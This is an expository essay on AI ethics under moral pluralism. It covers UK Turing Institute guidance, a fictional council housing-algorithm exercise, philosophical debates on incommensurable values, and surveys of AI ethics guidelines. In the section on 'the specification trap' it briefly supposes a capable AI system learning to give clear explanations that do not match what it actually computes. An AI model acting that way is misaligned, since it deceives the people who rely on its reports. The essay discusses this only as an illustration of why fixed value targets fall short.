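# AI Ethics Under Moral Pluralism Without a Fixed List of Values

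## The problem and the guidance that states it

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people ought to design, buy and use artificial intelligence. Its practical guidance is usually a short list of values, such as fairness, autonomy or privacy, that a company or public body checks a project against. Moral pluralism, the view that there are several basic moral values that do not reduce to one, makes such lists harder to defend. So does disagreement among thoughtful people about which values matter, what they mean and which comes first. If no list is generally accepted, it is not obvious where guidance on AI should begin.

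The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for artificial intelligence, has given British civil servants one answer in a set of training workbooks. One of the exercises illustrates the difficulty.

### A council that needs houses

*AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) asks civil servants to play the planning team of a fictional borough with a housing crisis. About half of the borough's residents rent, 60% of them from private landlords. Homelessness applications have risen by a quarter in three years, and the number of households in temporary accommodation by 53%. The council wants 10,000 new homes within ten years, half of them affordable. To meet that target, the team must open far more sites to developers and read far more applications than its current procedure allows.

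That procedure is slow, partly because it involves a lot of talking to people. Developers, landowners and estate agents propose sites, officials check each one by hand, and residents can object at a public consultation. These steps can take ten months. A developer then applies for permission to build on an accepted site, and officials consult the neighbours before deciding, which can take another three months per application.

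The council suggests using a machine-learning model, a program that learns patterns from data, to classify every site in the area as suitable or unsuitable for housing. The model would cover places that nobody has put forward, such as council buildings fit for conversion and private plots whose owners might accept an offer. Officials would review the sites it marks as suitable, and residents would have three months to comment on the resulting list. Every site on the list would then count as approved for development. Officials would only check an application against building design standards, which would take two working weeks. They would no longer consult the neighbours.

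So the plan keeps one consultation and drops the other. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) retells the case in a few lines and leaves out the consultation that survives. In that version, housing comes faster, but the long consultations through which council staff and residents come to talk to and trust each other are lost. The fuller version is harder to judge because residents would still have a say, though an earlier one, and about a long list of sites rather than the plot next door.

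Leslie and colleagues invented reactions for the team to debate, set in places where councils have already used the model. A columnist praises a council's "genuine care" for people who need homes. An environmentalist complains that councils are failing to care for the few green spaces where families and friends can meet. A resident whose local garden is about to be replaced by 100 affordable homes says that many neighbours never knew of the plan and now cannot refuse it. The resident calls this "no respect for residents". Another person is delighted that an algorithm is at last protecting historically marginalised communities.

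The columnist and the environmentalist use the same word but take opposite sides, because one is thinking of people without homes and the other of parks. A planning team that discusses the proposal in these terms could misunderstand one another. Before its members argue about how much weight care or respect deserves, they need some agreement on what the words cover and whose interests they have in mind. Leslie and colleagues make this the first job of any project team, and describe it as building an accessible "moral vocabulary".

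### Values, principles and lists

A value is something people consider worth protecting or promoting, such as autonomy, fairness or, in the housing case, the contact between residents and council staff. A principle is a general statement of what a value requires people to do. Someone might draw the principle "ask the neighbours before you approve a building" from autonomy, though another person who values autonomy just as highly might draw a different one. A value list is a set of values or principles that its makers offer as the common basis for judging AI systems. It is fixed if they mean it to hold for every purpose and do not intend to revise it.

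Writers on AI ethics use these words loosely, and many lists called "principles" mix the two. Leslie (2019) explains in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* that most of the content comes from two older traditions. Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, contributed respect for individual autonomy, protection from harm, concern for the wellbeing of others, and equitable treatment. Human rights contributed equal freedom and dignity under the law, civil, political and social rights, the recognition of every human being as a person, and the right to take part in the life of the community. Bioethicists mainly want to protect individuals whose interests a technology affects. Human rights are entitlements, and in the UK the Human Rights Act 1998 gives them legal force, so a council must respect them whatever its staff think about moral philosophy.

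Leslie and colleagues point out that human rights and bioethics both grew out of resistance to concrete wrongs. The modern human rights instruments were a response to the genocides of the mid-twentieth century. Bioethics took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, after the exposure of experiments on people who had not consented. One was the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. On their account, AI ethics also started from harm and borrowed its language from these two traditions. This history suits their own argument, which also starts from harm.

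More lists followed. Leslie and colleagues mention dozens of frameworks from universities, governments, companies and charities. The UK government's older overview, *Data ethics and AI guidance landscape*, includes five principles that the OECD's mostly rich member countries adopted in May 2019, and a G20 set that draws on them. The British government has itself published several lists. A 2023 white paper had five principles for regulators, the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) has ten for public bodies, and another government framework, discussed below, has seven. The playbook's first principle, that civil servants should know what AI is and what its limitations are, is more sound advice than a moral value. An official looking for a single list will find several and need a reason to choose one.

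### The Turing guidance

The Institute set up its Public Policy Programme in May 2018 to help governments use data science and AI. From November 2018 to April 2019, the Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence reviewed how the public sector could use AI and found that project teams wanted more specific guidance. As a result, they published *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* on 10 June 2019. They turned to the Institute for guidance on ethics and safety. One chapter of the print version, *A guide to using AI in the public sector*, only summarises the Institute's guidance and refers readers to the full text.

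David Leslie, who directs the Institute's research on ethics and responsible innovation, wrote that full text for the officials who run departments and deliver projects. Four broad values (Respect, Connect, Care and Protect, or the "SUM Values") help a team consider whether a project is permissible. Four more practical principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency) guide how the team builds the system, and a governance procedure applies both the values and the principles throughout the project.

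In 2021 the UK's National AI Strategy recommended updating the guidance. The Institute spent the next two years on the update, with money from the Office for Artificial Intelligence and a public research council, and produced a programme of eight workbooks. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) introduces the series, and most of the other volumes apply one part of the guidance to one public service, such as fairness to healthcare, safety to transport and accountability to education. The two that contain the housing case have thirteen authors and cover sustainability, which here means continuing attention to a system's effects on people and society, not only its energy use. The first four workbooks were out by December 2023, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI*, and the sustainability volumes appeared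 on the preprint server arXiv in 2024. The workbooks are for civil servants who attend or run training workshops, and the Ministry of Justice helped test the exercises.

The 2019 guide and the workbooks differ somewhat in official standing. The guide is full government guidance, since two government bodies published it jointly with the Institute. The workbooks expand it on the recommendation of a government strategy, but they appear under the Institute's name. Neither has the force of law. Leslie and colleagues say that their main tool, a documented review of how a project may affect people, does not replace the data protection and equality assessments that public bodies must already carry out.

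Leslie said in 2023 that the original guidance was widely used, and The Alan Turing Institute has made a version for at least one ministry, the Department for Business and Trade (*Process Based Governance in Action*, 2024). In August 2026 the Institute still had the eight workbooks online as modules, though its description of the programme there does not include the number of teams using them.

The government has since turned its attention to other guidance. Its central text on the subject is now the *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, which officials revised in December 2025 and issued with a self-assessment tool, as Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) announced. Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* includes an interactive version of the framework in its plans for 2026, and the official page of *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector*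 features the playbook but not the workbooks. The framework keeps the Turing material as a set of links, including ones to the 2019 guide and a later workbook on safety. It opens with a value list of seven principles (transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability), but where two of them conflict it recommends "meaningful and inclusive deliberation", a phrase that Leslie and colleagues use for the same purpose. A civil servant in 2026 is probably more likely to meet the Turing approach through this framework than in a workshop.

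### Three claims

The position that Leslie and colleagues take on values consists of three claims, which a reader can accept or reject one at a time:

1. No fixed or universally accepted list of values can serve as the starting point for AI ethics.
2. The real hazards of data-driven systems can.
3. Where values conflict, people should settle the matter by deliberation, an exchange of reasons among those who must reach or accept the decision.

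Leslie and colleagues offer very little argument for the first claim. They write that values are "historically relative and contextually situated" and that, given the moral and cultural variety of modern life, it is "reasonable to assume" that no list will be adequate. The only source they cite for this is Leslie's 2020 article on AI and COVID-19. The claim also combines two questions that are better kept separate. Whether everyone accepts a list depends on what people believe, while whether the list is fixed depends on what its makers intend to do with it. A list could be very widely accepted and still open to revision, or closed to revision and accepted by hardly anyone, so evidence on one question does not settle the other.

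The second claim is that researchers should start with what AI systems do or may do to people, such as weakening their control over their own lives or repeating old patterns of discrimination, and work back to the values at stake, rather than first asking which values are right. The result is still a list, the four SUM Values. Leslie and colleagues reject a fixed value list, but they call theirs a "launching point" for conversation and deny that it is a comprehensive inventory, so it is not fixed in the sense above.

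The third claim, about deliberation, does not depend on the other two. The government's framework starts from a list and still recommends deliberation, while a team could start from hazards and then vote or leave the decision to a minister. In the invented borough, officials who followed the second claim would begin with what residents and homeless families each stand to lose. If they also followed the third, they would deliberate with both groups about those losses, but they would still have to decide whether to adopt the model.

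Two passages in the guidance are in some tension with the first claim. One is Leslie's 2019 definition of AI ethics, which bases the whole field on "widely accepted standards of right and wrong". This does not flatly contradict the 2023 text, because widely accepted standards need not be universally accepted or form a list. But the definition raises the question of how widely a standard must be accepted, and by whom.

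The other passage is in the 2023 text itself. Two pages after denying that any universally accepted list is available, Leslie and colleagues report that the dozens of AI ethics frameworks "have converged around common values". They credit bioethics and human rights for the groundwork, and describe human rights as resting on universal principles. If the convergence is real and deep, something close to a common list may exist after all. But it may equally be an agreement among the fairly small number of people who write AI ethics frameworks, many of whom had read the same literature.

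## What moral pluralism says and what follows from it

Leslie and colleagues doubt that any list of values will be adequate, citing the moral and cultural variety of modern life. This variety could mean that there are many values, or that people have many opinions about values. Philosophers call both "pluralism", but they have different consequences for anyone who wants to write a list.

### One basic value or several

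Almost everyone is a pluralist in a weak sense, since people ordinarily treat happiness, liberty and friendship as different things worth having. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), therefore distinguishes non-foundational from foundational pluralism. Non-foundational pluralists think that people choose among several values, all of which matter because they contribute to one more basic value. Someone who thinks privacy and fairness are good only because they make people happier is a pluralist of this kind, but is also a monist, a believer in a single basic value. Foundational pluralists, whose view is the only controversial one of the two, hold that there are several basic values and no further value that includes them all.

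It can be hard to tell whether someone is a monist or a pluralist. "Wellbeing" sounds like one value, but it may be a name for several things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. If so, as Mason points out, a theory on which only wellbeing matters is monist in name only.

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross gave pluralism one of its classic forms. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) opposed the view that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. He observed that people who keep a promise usually do so because they promised, not because they have worked out the consequences. Ross would not hesitate to keep his promise even if he could do exactly as much good by helping a stranger, so something besides the amount of good must count.

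Ross listed seven kinds of duty: fidelity (keeping promises and telling the truth), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence (improving other people's condition), self-improvement, and not injuring others. He called them "prima facie" duties. An act of one of these kinds is a person's actual duty unless another morally significant feature of the act outweighs it. In the fictional borough in the Turing workbooks, beneficence favours approving homes quickly. Fidelity may favour consulting the neighbours, if years of consultation amount to an implicit promise to continue. Ross had no formula for such a conflict. An official would have to study the situation and form an opinion about which duty was more pressing, much as a reader does about whether a poem is beautiful on the whole.

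Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas who did most to make pluralism famous, was more concerned with politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he attacked the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. Berlin thought that liberty can clash with equality, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness, even when nobody has misunderstood any of them. He denied that there is a "common currency" for measuring such values, or a rule that always puts one of them first. He still had priorities, and wrote that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering. Ross similarly considered the duty not to injure people more stringent than the duty to help them.

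Pluralism owes much of its appeal to the experience of hard choices. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that people who have chosen rightly may still have good reason to regret what they gave up. If only one thing matters and they got more of it, they seem to have nothing to regret. Thomas Hurka defended monism with an example in which someone must give either five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. Giving the ten is right, but the first person gets nothing, and that is a real loss. Mason objects that this is not a moral loss in the monist's own terms, because only the quantity of pleasure matters morally, not who has it.

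Monists have the stronger case on explanation. A monist can say what makes the things on a list values, for example that each contributes to wellbeing, while a pluralist has to stop at the list. The monist can also explain much of why choosing is difficult, since pleasure and knowledge may be different sources of the same basic value, and a source may contribute less the more of it someone already has. Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles is not better if there really are several values. That seems right, but it does not explain what the values on the list have in common.

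This dispute matters less to people who write guidance than one might expect, because monists can recommend a list of values too. Monists often distinguish what makes an act right from the best way of deciding what to do. Someone who believes that only wellbeing matters could still advise officials to check their projects for privacy, fairness and safety, because officials who tried to calculate total wellbeing would make more mistakes.

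### Relativism, uncertainty and disagreement

Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint. Pluralists need not agree, since one can believe in several values without treating all value systems as equally true. Berlin compared relativism to taste in coffee, where one person likes it white, another likes it black, and there is nothing more to discuss. He thought that people can understand the values of other cultures as values, and that some values, including liberty, are valid for all human beings even where few have recognised them. The political theorist Steven Lukes adds that relativists explain moral conflict away, because if liberalism is right for liberals and cannibalism is right for cannibals, the two groups have no quarrel. Pluralists think that competing values often have a claim on the same person.

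Berlin's critics have accused him of relativism, partly because he described values as both human creations and objective without making clear how they could be both. Leslie and colleagues' remark that values are "historically relative" could also be read as relativism, or it could mean only that people in different periods have emphasised different values, which a monist could accept.

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral claims are true. A monist can be uncertain about what the one basic value is. Ross, a pluralist, was certain of his general principles, which he thought as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic, and uncertain only about what to do in particular cases. More knowledge can reduce uncertainty, but it cannot supply a common measure where none exists. Tucker illustrates this in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* with heat and intelligence. Someone who knew everything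 about both would still have no scale for comparing an amount of one with an amount of the other.

Disagreement is also a separate matter, because it is a fact about people. An official working alone can face a conflict between privacy and safety even when nobody disagrees. Two monists can disagree about what matters if one believes that only pleasure does and the other believes that only the satisfaction of desires does.

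The American political philosopher John Rawls blurred this distinction when he used the name "reasonable pluralism" for a kind of disagreement, the variety of religious, philosophical and moral outlooks among people who reason well and in good faith. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* describes this variety as effectively permanent in modern societies. Rawls explained it by the "burdens of judgment", ordinary obstacles to agreement that don't involve prejudice or self-interest. The evidence on a moral or political question is often complex, and people who agree about which considerations are relevant may still weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's experiences shape their judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, such disagreement arises from the normal working of human reason in fairly favourable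 conditions, so there is no reason to expect better education or more goodwill to end it.

A person can accept all this without believing in several basic values. Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, called Rawls's use of the word "pluralism" misleading. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* reports that Larmore considers it an advantage of the burdens of judgment that they do not rest on value pluralism, which is itself controversial. Pluralism may still help to explain why reasonable people disagree. If several basic values bear on a case and no formula combines them, careful people will probably combine them differently. John Kekes, another pluralist, drew the practical lesson that an opponent in a dispute nobody can resolve need not be wicked.

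### Incommensurable, incomparable and on a par

Two values are incommensurable if they lack a common measure for trading one against the other. More precisely, Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* defines two items as incommensurable if no cardinal unit, such as a dollar, can represent the value of both. The idea comes from geometry. The Pythagoreans, who recognised only whole numbers and their ratios, discovered that no such number gives the length of a square's diagonal in units of its side, though they could still see that the diagonal was longer.

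Incomparability is a stronger condition. Chang defines two items as incomparable if no positive relation of value holds between them in a given respect. "Better than" is a positive relation because it describes how two things compare, while "not better than" only describes how they do not. A comparison has to specify the respect because nothing is simply better than something else. For example, cheese is better than chalk in taste, but not for writing on a blackboard.

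Incomparable things are always incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit of measurement, but things without a common unit can often still be compared. For example, justice and mercy may have no common unit, but punishing crimes proportionately does more for a state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Some philosophers use "incomparable" and "incommensurable" interchangeably, which makes it easy to conclude wrongly that things without a common unit cannot be compared.

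Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another. Suppose a council must choose between two systems for detecting falls in older tenants' flats. Design A protects privacy by recording only people's outlines and deleting them after 24 hours. Design B is safer because it sends full video to a control room, where staff notice some falls that the outlines do not reveal. After careful thought, the council judges that neither design is better for the tenants overall. The supplier of A then offers A+, which deletes the outlines after 23 hours. A+ is slightly better than A, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. But it would be odd if one hour made that difference.

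The argument runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and A is not better, worse or equally good in relation to B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces versions of this argument to decision theorists of the 1950s. The best-known example is Joseph Raz's, in which a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang objects that this follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. She proposes a fourth, being "on a par".

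Chang argues for parity by comparing Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they do not seem equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang thinks it implausible that one small step up the series could make comparison impossible. She concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. If neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which she calls parity.

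John Broome thinks that the comparison is merely vague. Versions of design A can be arranged in a line, from one that keeps the outlines for a year to one that keeps nothing. B may be clearly better than the versions at one end and clearly worse than those at the other. In between, it may be neither true nor false that B is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome argues that this middle zone cannot consist of versions for which "B is better" and "B is worse" are both plainly false. He relies on the principle that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Chang answers that so slight an asymmetry would settle the comparison only if value came in units, which is the point in dispute. Other philosophers have produced counterexamples to the principle, and the case for the vagueness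 view now rests more on its simplicity. Everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague, so we may not need incomparability or parity as well.

A sceptic could also reject the opening premise and say that one of the designs is better, though the council cannot tell which. That would make it a case of moral uncertainty. The small-improvement argument is a good reason to doubt that every pair of options has a precise ranking, but it does not establish why some pairs lack one. The explanation matters in practice on Chang's view, because she holds that people can justify choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable. A council could therefore justify choosing between designs that are on a par, but not between incomparable ones.

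### From several values to no list

Someone who wanted to derive the absence of a value list from pluralism might argue like this:

1. There are several basic values.
2. These values are incommensurable.
3. So there is no single scale or fixed ranking for all of them.
4. A list of values can be a common basis for judging AI systems only if it has such a scale or ranking.
5. So no list can be a common basis for judging AI systems.

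The opening premise is plausible, though monists reject it. It does not by itself imply that values are incommensurable. Tucker distinguishes weak pluralists, who believe that several different properties make things good, from strong pluralists such as Berlin, who believe that there are several kinds of goodness. A weak pluralist can think that beauty and pleasure each add some amount of the same goodness to the world, and those amounts could be measured on a single scale.

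Incommensurable values by definition cannot be measured on a single scale, but they may still have a fixed ranking. A council could place safety above convenience in every case without a unit for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin calls this weak incommensurability. In the moderate form, there is no general scale or principle, but people can still judge between values case by case. In the radical form, people cannot compare values at all and can only follow a preference or choose arbitrarily. Berlin certainly went beyond the weak form, but it is unclear from his writings whether he held the moderate or the radical one. Only a pluralism at least as strong as the moderate form therefore rules out a fixed ranking.

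A list of values does not need a ranking, as Ross's shows. He gave no formula for combining his seven duties, yet he thought that people who reflect on them are more likely to act rightly than people who do not. He regarded the principles on the list as certain, but he offered it "without claiming completeness or finality", so it was not fixed. Even Berlin believed that human beings share a core of values, which explains why they agree that slavery and the Nazi gas chambers were wrong. He distrusted complete descriptions of human nature, but his view of conflict does not rule out writing that core down. His pluralism does rule out a list that settles every conflict without further judgement.

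Leslie and colleagues claim that no list of values is fixed or universally accepted. To show that none is universally accepted, they need the premise that thoughtful people continue to disagree about which values belong on the list. The burdens of judgment make some lasting disagreement likely, but it need not extend to every entry. Two officials who disagree about how much privacy matters may both want it on the list. They may even want it there for different reasons, a possibility Rawls developed in his idea of an overlapping consensus.

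Enough disagreement would prevent any list of values from being universally accepted, whether or not pluralism is true. Even if there were only one basic value, people might not agree on what it is. Pluralism is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for the claim that no list is universally accepted. The claim that no list can be fixed requires a different premise, for instance that new technology gives old values a new meaning. Richard Arneson finds a comparable gap in political philosophy. In *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, he rejects the argument that, because the goods people choose between are incommensurable, people should be free to live as they choose.

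### The specification trap

Developers often train an AI system towards a fixed target that stands in for human values, such as a set of written principles or a reward model. A reward model is a program that has learned from people's rankings of a system's outputs to predict which ones they would prefer. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) relies more directly on Berlin to argue that no fixed target is enough to keep a system's behaviour in line with human values as the system becomes more capable, meets new situations and acts more independently.

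The argument combines three problems. Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, as David Hume observed. Human values are plural and often incommensurable, as Berlin held. And a fixed description of values will go out of date because AI systems change the world in which people use the words. For example, a developer might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. A more capable system may learn to give clear explanations that do not match what it actually computes. "Transparency" could then mean either clear explanation or accurate explanation, which the original target did not distinguish.

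Spizzirri's argument about utility functions depends on Berlin's view. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so any two outcomes are either equal or one is better. Spizzirri argues that incommensurable values have no such ordering, and that no utility function can therefore represent them completely. The lack of a common unit of value is not enough to show this, because numbers can record an order without measuring amounts, as finishing positions in a race do. A developer could number any finite set of ranked outcomes this way. The utility function fails only if, for some pairs of outcomes, neither is better and the two are not equal. If the small-improvement argument is sound, such pairs exist, and it doesn't matter here whether they are incomparable or on a par. If Broome is right that the comparisons are vague, many different utility functions might fit human values about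 equally well, which would be awkward for a developer but would not mean that no utility function fits.

A developer could instead keep several objectives separate and discard an option only when another is at least as good on all of them and better on one. Spizzirri considers this a real improvement but replies that the system must still pick one of the remaining options, whether by weighting the objectives implicitly, choosing arbitrarily or asking a human every time. This reply also depends on a fairly radical reading of Berlin. Williams, a pluralist himself, called it "utterly baseless" to assume that people can weigh two considerations only by means of a third that the two share. If he was right, a choice by judgement is neither arbitrary nor based on a hidden common measure, though it remains open whether a machine could make one.

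Some of Spizzirri's other criticisms would hold even if Berlin were wrong. People who rank outputs for a reward model have conflicting values, and a developer who averages their rankings or counts votes will override minorities. Spizzirri attributes this to incommensurability, but disagreement is enough to cause it, even if one rater is right about everything and the rest are wrong. Spizzirri also objects that the instruction to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. This is true of any list without a priority rule, including Ross's.

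Hume's point and the point about changing meanings do not depend on Berlin. Spizzirri adds that the known remedies for the three problems undermine one another in pairs. Two of these conflicts depend on pluralism. The third would remain without it, because developers who respond to changing meanings by collecting more data on what people choose may still interpret the new data with outdated concepts.

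Pluralism also does little to show that a fixed target is worse than a changing one. Spizzirri would prefer systems whose values stay open to revision as they interact with people, but accepts that such a system would still have to act when values conflict. Both kinds of system face that difficulty, so the case against fixed targets depends mainly on the claim that meanings change. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside supervision. The model that sorts building sites for the invented borough is probably such a tool, so a planning team could accept most of Spizzirri's argument and still start with a list.

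## Whether any list of values is universally accepted

Finding out whether everyone accepts some list of values takes surveys and fieldwork. Since 2019, researchers have collected hundreds of AI guidelines and counted the values in them. People who believe in a common list point out that the same few words appear in most of these documents, while doubters reply that no word appears in all of them.

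A list of values can be "accepted" in at least four senses. People may use the same words, mean the same things by them, or rank the values in the same order when they conflict, or their governments may have formally adopted the list. Agreement of one sort does not guarantee any other. Two officials can both endorse "fairness" and mean different things by it. Officials who agree on what fairness and privacy mean can still disagree about which should take priority. A government can sign a declaration that hardly any of its citizens have heard of.

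### The same words

In the best-known count, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, nearly all released after 2016. They sorted the values into eleven clusters, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, not doing harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence appeared in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

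The "justice and fairness" cluster covers equality, diversity, accessibility, the chance to challenge a decision, and redress for people whom a decision has wronged. A company that promised accessible products and a regulator that demanded compensation for victims of discrimination would both count towards the 68. The figure therefore overstates how many writers meant the same thing. But a value's absence from a document is poor evidence of disagreement, since people who leave a value out do not necessarily reject it. For example, one of the 84 documents is a report on AI and privacy by Norway's data protection authority, whose staff could care about solidarity without having a reason to mention it there.

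The sample is also lopsided. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of the documents, while African and South American countries appear only through international bodies. Some organisations count more than once. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has three reports in the sample, and the engineers' association IEEE has two versions of the same guide.

Two of the three researchers repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, found 116 documents in February 2020, this time leaving out intergovernmental organisations. The same five clusters were the most common, and again none appeared in every document. Privacy, justice and fairness varied least between the Council's member states, its observer states and the rest of the world. This is not really independent confirmation,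 because the researchers used the 2019 list as one of their starting points and reused its categories. The regional comparison also used a lenient test, since the software counted a theme as present if a single matching expression occurred anywhere in a document. The researchers could only include documents in languages they spoke, all of them European.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI ethics*, sorting the principles in 200 documents from 37 countries into 17 groups. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, transparency appeared in 82.5% of the documents, security in 78%, justice in 75.5%, privacy in 68.5% and accountability in 67%. Doubling the sample did little to improve its geographic balance, as 58 documents came from the United States, seven from Latin America and one from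 Africa. Corrêa and colleagues note that 17 African states have data protection laws, so Africans are clearly discussing these issues, but not in published guidelines that the search would find.

Almost two thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, so the reviews mostly describe writing from a short period. The most common principles also changed over time. In 2014, they were fairness, reliability and dignity, and transparency was not in the top ten. By 2018, transparency was the most common. The 2014 ranking is probably based on only a few documents, but the change is still a reason not to treat the top five as permanent.

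Corrêa and colleagues report that an earlier review by Fjeld and colleagues found fairness and non-discrimination in all 36 of the prominent sets of principles it examined, and privacy and accountability in 97%. A value is more likely to appear in every document when the sample is smaller and more selective. Still, "fairness" is the word in AI ethics that comes closest to universal use.

The totals also conceal differences between kinds of organisation. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared 14 guidelines from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private companies. They counted 49 principles altogether. Some of the differences were large:

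| Principle | Public bodies | Experts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 85.7% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Explainability | 92.9% | 85.7% | 50% |
| Freedom | 71.4% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 71.4% | 42.9% | 8.3% |
| Sustainability | 57.1% | 35.7% | 16.7% |

Whether freedom belongs to the "common ground" depends on which guidelines a reviewer samples. It appears in 19 of the 40 guidelines, so a reviewer who kept only majority values would drop it. Among the 28 guidelines that did not come from companies, it appears in 68%. The result therefore depends on how many companies the reviewer includes, which has nothing to do with whether freedom matters. Rudschies and colleagues suspect that companies favour principles that the law already requires or that engineers know how to satisfy. The gap between company guidelines and the rest may be smaller than it looks, because five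 of the companies endorse human rights in general, which include freedom.

Later comparisons reach much the same conclusion. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares the approaches of the European Union, the United States and China. It reports substantial convergence on transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, but states that no set of principles is universal or covers every use of AI. It supports both points with literature from 2019 to 2021, so it adds little new evidence. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, a five-year update of South Korea's list, likewise notes that the number and content of the principles differ between countries, think tanks and companies.

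### Seven rules in sixty societies

We can't safely generalise from the few people who write AI guidelines to all of humanity. The best evidence that people share some values comes from anthropology. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living together. They used game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do, to identify seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property. They predicted that people everywhere would consider all seven morally good.

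Curry and colleagues used an archive of ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living with a community. The 60 societies came from a standard sample covering six world regions, and the archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society. The researchers gathered 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms, and coders decided whether each paragraph described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 resulting observations, 961 were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. One anthropologist wrote that they admired open stealing because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

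John Locke wrote in 1690 that hardly any moral rule could be named that some society did not slight or condemn. Curry and colleagues looked for a society that condemned any of seven moral rules and found none, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that moral values vary without limit. But the lack of condemnation doesn't show that every society accepts the rules. Curry and colleagues found evidence of respect for property in 54 societies, of helping family in 47, and of fairness in only nine. On average, a society's records supported 4.4 of the seven rules. They reasonably attribute the gaps largely to incomplete records, since they found more rules in societies about which anthropologists had written more.

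The coding may also have been biased towards finding that people considered a behaviour good, because coders were told that a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" was enough to show this. Fairness was especially hard to code because two of the researchers counted only cases in which people divided something to end or prevent a dispute, while a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, also counted ordinary sharing. Their initial agreement on this category was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed the cases until they agreed and settled on the strict definition, which partly explains why fairness is so rare in the results.

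The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, doubted that the seven rules cover all of morality. He suspected that every community on earth would consider it wrong to walk up to someone and punch them in the face, which none of the seven rules forbids. A rule can also be present in every society without every member accepting it. Bloom mentioned friends who believe that family ties have no special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors.

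Even if all seven rules were universal, they would be a strange basis for AI guidance. Only fairness regularly appears on lists of AI values. Curry and colleagues did not test privacy or transparency, and few officials would want to add bravery or obedience to elders to those lists. Both the seven rules and the Turing Institute's SUM Values include "respect", but the rule means deference to people higher in a hierarchy, while the SUM value concerns the dignity of each person.

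### The same meanings

Societies can share a moral rule and still disagree about what it covers. Curry and colleagues found respect for property in nearly every society, but noticed that societies differed considerably over who could own what. Some allowed people to own other people, so a slaveholder and an abolitionist may both sincerely condemn theft while disagreeing about whether a person can be property.

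Transparency is the most common value in AI guidelines, but its meaning is one of the least settled. Jobin and colleagues found that writers disagreed about what developers should disclose, with proposals including source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, the evidence for using it, and investments in AI. Data protection authorities and non-profit organisations mostly wanted audits, while companies tended to suggest technical solutions. Publishing the source code of a benefits system would satisfy some of these writers, but it would not help a claimant find out why their payments stopped.

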